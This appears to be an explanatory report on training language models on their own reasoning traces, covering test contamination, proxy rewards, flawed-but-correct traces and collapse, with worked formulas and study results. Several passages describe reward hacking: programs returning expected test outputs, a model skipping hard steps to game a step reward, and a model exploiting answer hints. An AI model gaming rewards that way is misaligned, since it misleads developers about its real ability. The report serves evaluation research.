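# Safeguards against contamination and shortcuts when language models are trained on their own reasoning

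## How a model is trained on its own reasoning, and what can mislead its developers

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Many then also train it on text it generates itself. The model attempts problems in mathematics, coding or logic and writes out its steps, which are called a reasoning trace (older papers say "rationale" or "chain of thought"). An automatic check selects the attempts that ended in a right answer, and the developers train the model on those. The updated model then tries again, and the repeated rounds are called a self-training loop.

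Developers train models on their own reasoning mostly to save money, since worked solutions from human experts are expensive and a model can produce any number of attempts. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the first well-known training loop of this kind for language models. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of successors and fits them to one cycle of generation, reward and optimization. The cycle also produces rising scores, which can mislead developers because scores can rise for reasons unrelated to better reasoning.

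### One round of the loop

In an invented example, a developer's training set contains thousands of problems, including this one: "A loaf needs 1.5 cups of flour. How many cups do 3 loaves need?" The answer is 4.5. The developer samples eight attempts at it from the model, and the traces differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Two traces multiply 3 by 1.5 and get 4.5. One adds 3 and 1.5 and also gets 4.5. Four round 1.5 up to 2 and answer 6, and the last misplaces the decimal point and answers 45.

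A verifier decides which attempts count as correct. For arithmetic, it can be a few lines of code that compare the final answer with an answer key. For programming problems, it runs the submitted program against tests, and for formal mathematics, it is a proof checker. Sometimes the verifier is another model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a simple rule for mathematics, in which an answer that matches the reference earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. DeepSeek left proofs out of this training data because their correctness is hard to determine.

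Such a verifier ignores everything before the final answer. It therefore takes little compute and is consistent, but its reward is a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for correctness and may not match it. In the flour example, three attempts match the answer key, but one of them adds 3 and 1.5 where it should multiply them, and gets the right answer only because both operations give 4.5.

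### Fine-tuning on survivors, or learning from fresh attempts

The simpler use of the verdicts is supervised fine-tuning. The developer discards the five failed traces and trains the model on the other three just as on human text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that every token of those traces becomes more probable. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) divide each round into a Generate step and an Improve step, and they start every Improve step from the original model to limit drift away from it. Filtering supplies no traces for a problem that the model never solves, so, as Zelikman and colleagues point out, progress ends when the model fails to solve anything new.

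In reinforcement learning, the developer uses the same verdicts to update the model after each small batch of attempts, then draws the next batch from the updated model. Singh and colleagues identify this sampling as the key difference from filtered fine-tuning, which collects a whole dataset from a frozen model before training and is easier to run with very large models. Developers often combine the two methods. DeepSeek's pipeline alternates between them, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs that each start from a fine-tuned checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one point in training.

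### What the update does

Write $x$ for a problem from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ for an attempt (trace and answer together), $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, and $r(x,y)$ for the verifier's reward. The objective, in the form that *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives it, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

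This is the average reward when one draws a problem at random and lets the model attempt it once. With a reward of 1 or 0 it equals the model's chance of success on a single attempt, as *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) notes. The usual name for that chance is pass@1. To raise it, training moves the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,].$$

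The gradient term on the right is the change that would make attempt $y$ more probable, and the reward is its weight. Failed attempts have weight zero, so the update only makes passing attempts more probable. Fine-tuning on the surviving attempts does the same, which is why Zelikman and colleagues describe their filter as an approximation to this gradient. No term in the formula depends on whether the steps make sense, so the trace that added 3 and 1.5 has the same weight as the two that multiplied.

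Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, changes the weights. It scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem, replacing the reward $r_i$ with an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

For the flour problem the mean reward is 0.375, so each of the three passing attempts gets about +1.29 and each of the five failures about −0.77. The update makes the passing attempts more likely and the failures less likely. (An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves much computation.) If all the attempts pass or all fail, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant that excludes such groups.

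DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question. If only one passes, its advantage is about +3.87; if 15 pass, each of those gets only +0.26. GRPO therefore reinforces a single trace most strongly when it succeeds on a problem the model nearly always fails, which is also when developers should suspect luck.

Many developers also subtract a penalty for drift. In *DéjàQ* (2026) the quantity to maximise is the reward minus $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and the KL divergence

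$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. It is zero when the two agree. The penalty is a weaker leash than it sounds. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so its penalty never measured the whole distance travelled, and *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the term altogether to encourage exploration.

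Alongside pass@1, developers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per independent attempt, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, so a developer who tracks only pass@1 can miss that the model has stopped solving some problems. For example, a model that solves each of ten problems half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. If after training it always solves eight of the problems and never solves the other two, both scores are 80%.

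### Three sources of misleading scores

A model's scores on its training problems are poor evidence of how well it solves new ones, because it has practised on the training problems. Developers therefore test the model on a held-out set of problems that are kept out of training. The set no longer serves this purpose if it is contaminated, meaning that its problems, their answers or close paraphrases appear in any data the model trained on, including the web text used before the model began training on its own reasoning.

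Decontamination means searching training data for test problems and removing the matches, so its effectiveness depends on what the search counts as a match. Suppose the flour question belongs to the held-out set. A search for shared runs of words will easily find an exact copy in the training data. It will probably miss a paraphrase such as "Three cakes each need one and a half cups of sugar. How much sugar is that in all?", which requires the same calculation but shares almost no wording. It will also miss a leaked answer sheet with the line "Question 17: 4.5", which contains no question text but could still help a model on a test that keeps its numbering.

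Self-training can also bring test questions into the training data. Yang and colleagues warn that problems written by a model can contain rephrased test questions that standard word-sequence matching misses. A loop in which the model invents its own exercises therefore needs a data gate, a rule that decides which exercises enter the training pool. A gate that checks only whether problems are solvable and well formed would admit the cake question.

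The boundary of contamination is not always clear. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaked test items from "task contamination", where the model has already trained on a benchmark's practice examples. In the paper's example, a model that has seen 10,000 school-style word problems may answer the next one from familiarity, with little reasoning. Self-training on a benchmark's own training problems deliberately creates this situation. This report does not count this as contamination, because no test question has leaked, but a gain on the matching test is weaker evidence of general ability than a gain on problems of another kind.

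A shortcut is a way of getting the right answer or the reward without the reasoning that the task was meant to require. Adding 3 and 1.5 instead of multiplying them is a small example. Both give 4.5, but if the recipe calls for 4 loaves, addition gives 5.5 and the correct answer is 6. A varied training pool weeds out shortcuts like this, but not those that work across the whole pool. For instance, DeepSeek's science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options. Sixteen blind guesses at a four-option question include at least one correct answer about 99% of the time, so almost every such group would contain a trace for the update to reinforce. In coding, a program can return the outputs that the tests expect without computing them. Researchers call it reward hacking when training pushes a model towards such behaviour, so that the proxy reward rises while real performance suffers.

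A clean held-out set offers little protection if it shares the training data's format and verifier, because the shortcut works there too. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that final-answer accuracy is weak evidence of reasoning and that evaluators should examine the traces. They want evaluators to check whether the steps are valid and whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness is much harder to establish, since a model can write a tidy derivation for an answer it reached another way.

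Reporting the best of several results can overstate a model's accuracy even when no test data has leaked and the model has learned no shortcut. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint after each of ten training rounds and tests each one on 30 held-out questions, but the training has no effect and true accuracy stays at 50%. Chance alone gives each measured score a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the highest of ten independent scores would average about 64%. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but it still raises the reported score, and it grows with every extra random seed or prompt format the developer tries. Reporting the best result is common practice. Zelikman and colleagues, for example, state that on one benchmark they ran the loop until performance levelled off and reported the best results, though that alone does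 not show that their score was inflated. The standard remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one held-out set and report its score on another that played no part in the choice.

### Collapse, where the model itself gets worse

Contamination, shortcuts and selection make a score overstate what the model can do. The model may be perfectly usable, or even somewhat better than before. Collapse is real damage: a fall in true accuracy or in the variety of the model's output during continued self-training. (It overlaps with "model collapse", the term for the loss of information in models that train on the output of earlier models.)

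The training reward can hide it completely. Suppose the developer has no answer key and rewards whichever answer is most common among the eight attempts. That answer is a pseudo-label, which means that the model produced it and training treats it as true. On the flour problem, four attempts give 6 and three give the correct answer, 4.5, so the loop rewards the attempts that rounded up. If a few rounds of this bring all eight attempts to 6, the average reward on the problem rises from 0.5 to 1 while the true accuracy falls from three in eight to zero. A sound answer key prevents this particular failure, but it does not prevent a loss of variety, as in the model that came to always solve eight problems and never solve two.

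Developers should respond to an inflated score by improving the measurement, and to a collapsing model by stopping training and returning to an earlier checkpoint. Both problems can occur together, in which case scores on a contaminated test may stay high well after the model has begun to deteriorate.

### Four safeguards

Held-out tests are the basic safeguard, but they work only as long as they stay uncontaminated and the developer does not consult them too often. To detect shortcuts that accuracy scores miss, someone reads the reasoning traces, or changes a number in a problem, such as 3 loaves to 4, and checks whether the answer changes correctly. Records of the training data, filters, checkpoints and every score taken let an outsider look for leaks and count how many results the headline result was chosen from. Stopping rules set in advance which measurement ends the training. Singh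 and colleagues, for example, continue each Improve step only while the reward on a separate validation set keeps rising. This rule applies to training within a round, and Yang and colleagues still consider it an open problem to decide how many rounds to run.

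## STaR: right answers reached by wrong reasoning

The trace that added 3 and 1.5 to get 4.5 would pass the filter in STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, because STaR checks only the final answer. Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford University and Google Research published the method in 2022 and applied it to GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J was far weaker than current models and added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, even with worked examples in its prompt. But many later systems kept STaR's filter, and the paper describes the bad reasoning that gets through it.

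### The method and its results

STaR needs a large set of questions with answers but only about ten worked examples. The developers place these examples before each question, and the model imitates them by writing a rationale and then an answer. If the model's answer matches the known one, the developers add the rationale and answer to the training set.

Zelikman and colleagues added a second attempt, called rationalization, to get traces for the questions the model answered wrongly. They show the model the correct answer and ask for a rationale that leads to it. In one of their prompts, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the option "grocery cart" is marked as correct. If the new trace ends in the right answer, they remove the hint from the prompt and train the model on the trace as if it had found the answer unaided.

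Zelikman and colleagues then fine-tune on all the surviving traces and begin the next round. They start every round of fine-tuning from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting (fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers). Restarting discards the previous round's parameters, but some of the faulty reasoning learned in that round carries over because the model that learned it generates the traces for the next round.

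STaR reached 89.5% accuracy on sums of up to five digits after 16 rounds, with the working written out column by column. GPT-J reached 76.3% after training on 10,000 sums without working. Rationalization made the early rounds much faster, raising accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32% in one round. Without it, the model had to get good at one length of number before it made progress on the next.

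The other two tests were CommonsenseQA, which asks five-option questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers.

| GPT-J, accuracy in % | CommonsenseQA (development set) | GSM8K (test set) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
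| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

The CommonsenseQA result attracted attention because GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. STaR also used less of the training data. Without rationalization, it kept traces for 69.7% of the training questions in CommonsenseQA and 25.0% of those in GSM8K. Rationalization added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA but only 0.6 on GSM8K, where the hints produced usable traces for 0.5% of the training questions.

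### What an answer filter lets through

STaR assumes that rationales leading to right answers are better than rationales leading to wrong ones. That is surely true on average, but how much better they are depends on how easily a model can reach a right answer by accident.

Suppose a model reasons soundly on 60% of questions, always getting those right, and guesses on the other 40%. With five answer options per question, a fifth of the guesses are correct, which is 8% of all attempts. Filtering for correct answers then keeps 68% of attempts, and about 12% of the kept traces (0.08/0.68) are guesses. With two options, half the guesses are correct, and the share rises to 25% (0.20/0.80).

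For the general case, let $s$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, $a$ the chance that a sound attempt passes the filter, and $g$ the chance that an unsound attempt passes. By Bayes' rule, the unsound share of the kept traces after one round is

$$b = \frac{(1-s)\,g}{s\,a + (1-s)\,g}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{b}{1-b} = \frac{1-s}{s}\cdot\frac{g}{a}.$$

In the second form, the odds that a trace is unsound are $(1-s)/s$ before filtering, and the filter multiplies them by $g/a$. If sound attempts always pass and unsound ones are blind guesses among $m$ options, then $g/a = 1/m$. The filter then cuts the odds by a factor of five on CommonsenseQA, two on true-or-false questions, and a thousand when the answer can be any integer from 0 to 999. A weaker model leaves a larger share of guesses among the kept traces. With $s = 0.2$, guesses make up 44% of those traces at five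 options and 67% at two.

Developers cannot observe $s$ directly, but they can observe the share $A$ of attempts that pass. Under blind guessing, $A = s + (1-s)/m$, and substituting for $s$ gives

$$b = \frac{1-A}{(m-1)\,A}.$$

For STaR's run on CommonsenseQA without rationalization, $A$ was 0.697, so blind guessing would account for 11% of the kept traces. The true figure may well be higher. Zelikman and colleagues note that simple heuristics, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, get about 30% right without reasoning, and setting $g = 0.3$ raises the estimate to 19%. Both percentages come from a toy model, and an actual count would require someone to read the traces.

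The average also hides where the bad traces sit. If the model reasons soundly on the easy 60% of questions and never on the hard 40%, then every trace it keeps for a hard question is a guess. Extra sampling makes this worse. Suppose the developer draws eight attempts at each five-option question and keeps one that passes. At least one of eight guesses succeeds on 83% of the hard questions, and the unsound share of the training set climbs from 12% to 36%. (Repeated rounds, in which the model trains on its survivors and the filter runs again, need a further assumption about what the model learns from a bad trace.)

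### Flaws in STaR's own traces

As an alternative to rationalization, Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more traces at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and STaR normally kept it low so that the model wrote roughly its most likely trace. Models trained with the extra samples were consistently worse than models trained with neither the extra samples nor rationalization. The researchers attributed this to a large increase in correct answers with incorrect reasoning. On arithmetic, the written working became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

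The STaR paper's appendix collects flawed CommonsenseQA traces that all reach the correct answer. Several are circular. Asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that learning about science would increase knowledge and therefore chose "increased knowledge". Another trace, about a singer whose foot caught on a wire, assumed in its first sentence that he would stumble. In a third, about a small dog barking at a squirrel, the model remarked that squirrels are not small dogs before choosing "tree". These examples show that such traces occur, but not how often.

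Rationalization introduces another shortcut. In some runs, the training data included prompts with hints still in them to keep the model practiced at using hints, and the model learned that the hinted answer was always right. In one trace, the model argues that a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France would be at the airport, then concludes "train station", which was the hinted answer. A hint can raise $g$ in the formula because a correct answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning when the prompt already contains it. In the full CommonsenseQA run, ordinary attempts succeeded on 78.2% of the training questions, and hints produced correct answers on another 8.5%, about two in five of the failures.

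In a small rating study, Zelikman and colleagues took 50 questions that both the untrained and the STaR-trained model had answered correctly. They gave each of 20 crowdworkers ten of the questions and asked them to rank three rationales for each, one from each model and one written by a person. The raters were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the untrained model's (p = .039). They were also 74% more likely to prefer it to the human-written one, but the human-written set was poor, and one explanation, "Rivers flow trough valleys", appears in it more than 400 times. Zelikman and colleagues reject the idea that this result shows human-level rationales. The study suggests that STaR improved the typical rationale, but it does not show how many were valid, since the raters only ranked them. It also did not test rationalization, because the STaR model used had been trained without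 it.

The paper ends by noting that STaR produces many poor rationales on tasks where a lucky guess is likely to be right, such as binary decisions, and it leaves filtering them out as an open problem. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) later tested STaR on such a task. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters reasoned about which of two replies was better, and the right answers came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences. After fine-tuning on the traces that picked the right reply, the model's accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.75% before.

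The formula predicts this, but contaminating guesses cannot be the whole explanation. Mahan and colleagues also used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make one text more probable than another, and paired traces that reached the right verdict with traces that reached the wrong one. Accuracy rose to 73.9%, although the labels still came from the final verdict alone. Failed traces evidently contain useful information that STaR discards. A model trained on rationalized traces matched the 73.9% model on questions like those in training but did worse than the untrained model on a different benchmark. Mahan and colleagues suspect a mismatch between reasoning written with the answer in view and reasoning the model writes unaided.

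### Certifying every step

A cleaner test of the bad-trace explanation would change only the filter. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) came close to this with a tool called LogicGuide. The model first translates the statements in a problem into formal notation. Before each formal inference, a theorem prover lists everything that follows in one step, and the model can choose only from that list. Each such inference is therefore valid, given the translation.

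Poesia and colleagues tested the guide on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false problems that take one to five steps and often use made-up concepts ("Every wumpus is feisty"). LLaMA 13B, which has 13 billion parameters, attempted 200 problems per round and trained on its successes for two rounds. Ordinary STaR, without the guide, produced no meaningful improvement on new problems. With the guide and all correct answers kept, accuracy rose from 72% to 80% after one round. Some of those traces were still bad because the model would reason validly for a few steps and then guess. When they kept only traces whose certified steps led all the way to the answer, accuracy reached 86%.

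Comparing the 80% and 86% results isolates the effect of the filter, because both runs used the guide and differed only in the filter. The unguided run is harder to compare because the guide also helps the model write better traces. A six-point gain from one mid-sized model on synthetic problems is modest evidence that the stricter filter helps, and the gain came even though that filter left the model with less data to learn from, at least in the first round.

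LogicGuide does not check the translation. In the paper's main accuracy tests, guided models formally derived a wrong answer in 1.6% of solutions, mostly after dropping a "not". Poesia and colleagues excluded a second dataset, ProofWriter, from the self-training experiment because its problems contain shortcuts to the answer that models quickly learn during fine-tuning.

Some evidence suggests that the benefit carries over to ordinary language. The same team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to synthetic logic problems, then tested it, without the guide, on reading-and-logic questions from graduate admissions tests. Before this fine-tuning, the model scored 52.5%. Training on unguided solutions, whose reasoning nobody had certified, raised the score to 58.3%, and training on guided ones raised it to 65%.

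### How often correct answers rest on invalid steps

Most reasoning is written in a form that theorem provers cannot check, so researchers rely on human readers or other models, and must first decide what counts as a flaw. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, observes that a correct answer with flawed steps is a false positive only if the developer means the reward to reflect valid reasoning. Rates of flawed reasoning are also hard to compare across papers because definitions of a flaw differ. For example, the audit prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) counts skipped steps and arithmetic slips as flaws, and a looser standard would find fewer.

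In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the model Qwen3-32B to look for invalid steps in solutions to mathematics problems that had reached the right answer. It found them in 20–40% of such solutions from three different models. On a benchmark with known labels, 85% of the solutions it flagged were flawed, and it flagged 91% of the flawed ones, so its errors are unlikely to explain most of the 20–40%. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with a reward based only on the final answer. The model's accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers that came from flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

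Team members also read samples of 20 correct solutions from a larger model with the same kind of training. They found flaws in 4 of 20 on the 2024 AIME (an American mathematics competition), 1 of 20 on the 2025 AIME, and 10 of 20 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The samples are tiny, but the high rate on multiple-choice questions fits the guessing argument. The model scored 51.0% on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, so the formula gives 32% as the share of blind guesses among its correct answers, compared with the 50% in which the readers found flaws and the 46% in which the judge model did.

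The formula fails badly on the AIME, where answers are integers from 0 to 999. With the model's accuracy of 38.9% on the 2024 problems, blind guesses should make up about 0.2% of correct answers, but the judge found flaws in the reasoning behind 15.5% of them. So $g$ must be far larger than $1/m$, and models must be reaching right answers through bad steps in ways that have little to do with luck.

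*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) catalogued some of the ways a model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. Four annotators examined solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on an answer-only reward. Sometimes the model tests a rule on a few cases and treats it as general. Sometimes it divides by a quantity without checking that it is not zero, or makes an error that later steps happen to cancel. In what the paper calls a miracle step, the correct expression suddenly appears after a muddled derivation.

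To find the source of the miracle steps, they made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other kinds of flaws. They take this as a sign that the model memorized answers from earlier training data, though they describe the link as correlational. If they are right, a large answer space protects less than the formula assumes, because a model that has memorized the answer can give it without guessing.

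Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues assembled 32 questions on which every correct answer from their small model had rested on flawed reasoning. They then tested four leading models of 2025 on those questions and judged the reasoning flawed in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The questions were chosen to provoke the problem, so the figures don't measure how common it is in general. Other papers also report the problem. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) examined full solutions to olympiad problems and concludes that grading by final answers grossly overestimates models' reasoning. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) reports that some models pick the right option first and then write faulty reasoning for it.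 On one set of true-or-false questions, this pattern made up about 96% of the faulty outputs of Gemma, a Google model.

### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

If rewarding only the final answer leaves flawed reasoning in place, a second model can check the steps. Ding and colleagues gave a fully correct solution a reward of 1, a right answer with a flawed step 0, and a wrong answer −1. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, so the effect of a 0 changes as the model improves. In a group with one sound solution, two flawed ones and five failures, the average is −0.5, so training still reinforces the flawed solutions. With five sound, two flawed and one failed, the average is +0.5, and training discourages the flawed ones. The researchers chose this design because flawed solutions seemed to help early on, when the model could produce few sound ones.

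The method raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.4% on the 2024 AIME, from 29.5% to 33.5% on the 2025 AIME, and from 51.0% to 53.1% on GPQA-Diamond. In the hand-read samples, flawed solutions fell from 15 in 60 to 9 in 60. But a score for steps is also a proxy reward that training can exploit. An earlier design rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error, and the model learned to write down only the steps it was confident about and skip the difficult ones.

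Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem, which a small trained model used to score solutions from 0 to 10. Compared with answer-only training, training with the marking schemes raised the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts at a 2024 AIME problem was both correct and soundly argued from 26.7% to 62.6%. Counting final answers alone, the figures were 57.9% and 83.9%, so requiring sound reasoning still lowered the result by about 21 points after the better training. Miracle steps fell by 71%. Harmless slips became more common, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed derivations.

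Those results depend heavily on Gemini, which wrote the marking schemes, supplied the scores that trained the small marker, and judged the final solutions. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human annotators and found good agreement and no bias towards their own method. They concede that they cannot separate the benefit of marking schemes from that of a strong teacher. Of the solutions to which the small marker gave full marks, 17.6% were flawed.

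An off-the-shelf process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, was worse than the marking-scheme model at spotting flawed solutions in the same study. It scored 0.38, compared with 0.69 for the marking-scheme model, where 1 would be perfect. This may be partly because of how developers label the steps that such models learn from. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) explains that a common method samples several continuations from a partial solution and labels the latest step by how often they reach the right answer. If a continuation corrects a mistake, the mistaken step gets credit. The method judges each step by the final answers that follow, much as STaR's filter judges whole solutions, so it also lets bad steps through.

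A step checker does more harm by approving bad steps than by rejecting good ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves that when a developer picks the best of many attempts, approving bad steps limits the quality achievable, while rejecting good steps mainly increases the number of samples needed. Similarly, in the one-round formula, the unsound share $b$ goes to zero as $g$ does, even if the checker rejects many sound traces. Developers who filter their own model's reasoning should therefore prefer a strict checker and accept the lost data. They will lose the most on hard problems, where the model writes few sound traces to begin with.

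## ReST-EM and its successors: held-out tests beyond the training score

Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept STaR's filter on final answers but dropped its hints, because in early trials the hints led to many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. They ran this method, ReST-EM, on PaLM 2, a family of Google models far more capable than GPT-J. They also tested the trained models on several tasks that differed from the training problems, and found mostly gains. Two later teams ran similar loops on smaller models and found losses that the usual test score did not show.

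### Training accuracy and test accuracy

The ReST-EM team trained its model on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set and the 2,342 programming exercises in the introductory part of APPS. In each Generate step, the model wrote 32 solutions per MATH problem and 64 per APPS exercise. The team used an answer key for MATH and test cases for APPS to identify the correct solutions. They kept at most ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the data, then fine-tuned the original model on what remained.

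The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between two steps. With $r$ equal to 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, the Generate step samples from

$$q(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which is the current model's own distribution restricted to correct solutions. The Improve step fits the model to $q$. If both steps were exact, a lower bound on the log-probability of success would never fall from one round to the next. But that guarantee covers only the training problems.

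Self-training added about six points to test accuracy. On MATH, the gain was 5.9 points for the small PaLM 2-S and 6.3 for the large PaLM 2-L. On APPS, it was 5.6 points for a small coding model and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L.

Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with every round, but test accuracy did not. On MATH, test accuracy improved only slightly after the first round, and PaLM 2-L went from 41% after the second round to 41.9% after the third. On APPS, the second round lowered the test score, and further rounds also lowered the score on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH. Repeated rounds still helped somewhat on MATH, where a single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached only 40.3%.

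A held-out test from the same source as the training problems catches this kind of overfitting well, because the two sets differ mainly in whether the model has trained on them. A developer who watched only training accuracy would have kept training on APPS after the model had started to get worse. A same-source test is much less useful for catching shortcuts, which usually work on both sets.

### What pass@k adds

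Singh and colleagues also compared PaLM 2-L's pass@k before and after training. The trained model was better at every $k$ they tried, and the gap was usually largest at $k=1$. If training had only concentrated the model on a few favored solutions, the original model should have caught up as $k$ grew. The trained model also did better when the researchers took the most common answer from 64 attempts on each MATH problem, scoring 48.8% against the original model's 44.0%.

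Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, reported less encouraging results. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of problems, including GSM8K and MATH. They first fine-tuned each model on the solutions supplied with the dataset, then trained it for several rounds on its own output. For these rounds they used fine-tuning on correct solutions, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, or the two in alternation.

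Pass@1 rose in all three versions, though it usually leveled off or slipped after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B started at 61.8% and reached 68.9% with fine-tuning, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with the mixture. Wu and colleagues then took the test problems that Mistral had failed before the self-training rounds and solved afterwards, and gave the earlier model up to 64 attempts at each. Its pass@k came close to 100%, and they concluded that self-training had mostly taught the model to select answers it could already produce.

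That conclusion is stronger for some datasets than for others. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so 64 blind guesses would include the right one more than 99.999% of the time, and a near-perfect score is almost no evidence of ability. Guessing is a less likely explanation for high scores on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number. Even there, a model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts has a pass@64 of 96%. Training the model to solve that problem reliably would be a real improvement for users, even if it still couldn't solve any problem that it could never solve before.

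Pass@k is therefore most informative when guessing is hard and when the developer reports several values of $k$ for the model both before and after training. It is also cheap to estimate. If $c$ of $M$ sampled attempts are correct, the estimate for one problem is

$$1 - \binom{M-c}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k},$$

the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $M$ include a correct one. With 2 correct attempts out of 50, pass@10 comes to about 36%. Averaging over the test problems gives the reported score.

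Wu and colleagues also measured variety directly. Across 50 attempts per problem, they counted distinct word sequences and distinct equations, and used a separate language model to compare the attempts' meanings. All three measures of variety fell over the rounds for both correct and incorrect solutions. A model can lose variety in its wording and methods and still solve as many problems, so this is consistent with the PaLM 2 result. The training also differed in that ReST-EM restarted from the original model every round, while Wu and colleagues kept training the latest one, so any narrowing could accumulate.

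### Harder problems and other domains

Loss of variety matters more if it leaves the model less able to handle unfamiliar problems. To test for this, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K's school-level word problems and tested it on a different kind of problem, the algebra problems in MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy on this out-of-distribution test fell with repeated fine-tuning and with the mixed method, but rose with DPO.

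They argue that the DPO gain came from easier problems at the expense of harder ones. Their evidence is a measure of the gap between the easiest and hardest levels,

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on level 1} - \text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}},$$

which grew during training. The measure can grow even when the model improves on both levels. If level 1 went from 60% to 70% and level 5 from 20% to 22%, the gap would widen from 0.67 to 0.69. A wider gap shows that the gains were uneven, and only the level 5 score itself can show whether the model got worse at hard problems. Singh and colleagues, who sorted MATH questions by how often the original PaLM 2-L solved them, found gains in all four bands, with the largest on questions it had solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

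Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, tested a wider range of problems. They took three small models, sampled solutions to GSM8K or MATH problems, and fine-tuned the models on the solutions with correct answers. Scores on the matching tests rose at first, but most scores on other datasets fell. They also tried to repair the damage by averaging the trained model's parameters with those of the original (merging). The table gives accuracy after one round, before merging had influenced the training, and after the first merge.

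| Model | Test | Original | After one round | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SVAMP | 7.3 | 35.8 | 5.9 |
| | ASDiv | 8.7 | 51.4 | 3.7 |
| | MathQA | 37.9 | 29.5 | 38.2 |
| | MMLU (science and mathematics) | 34.2 | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SVAMP | 77.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 |
| | ASDiv | 82.8 | 72.5 | 76.4 |
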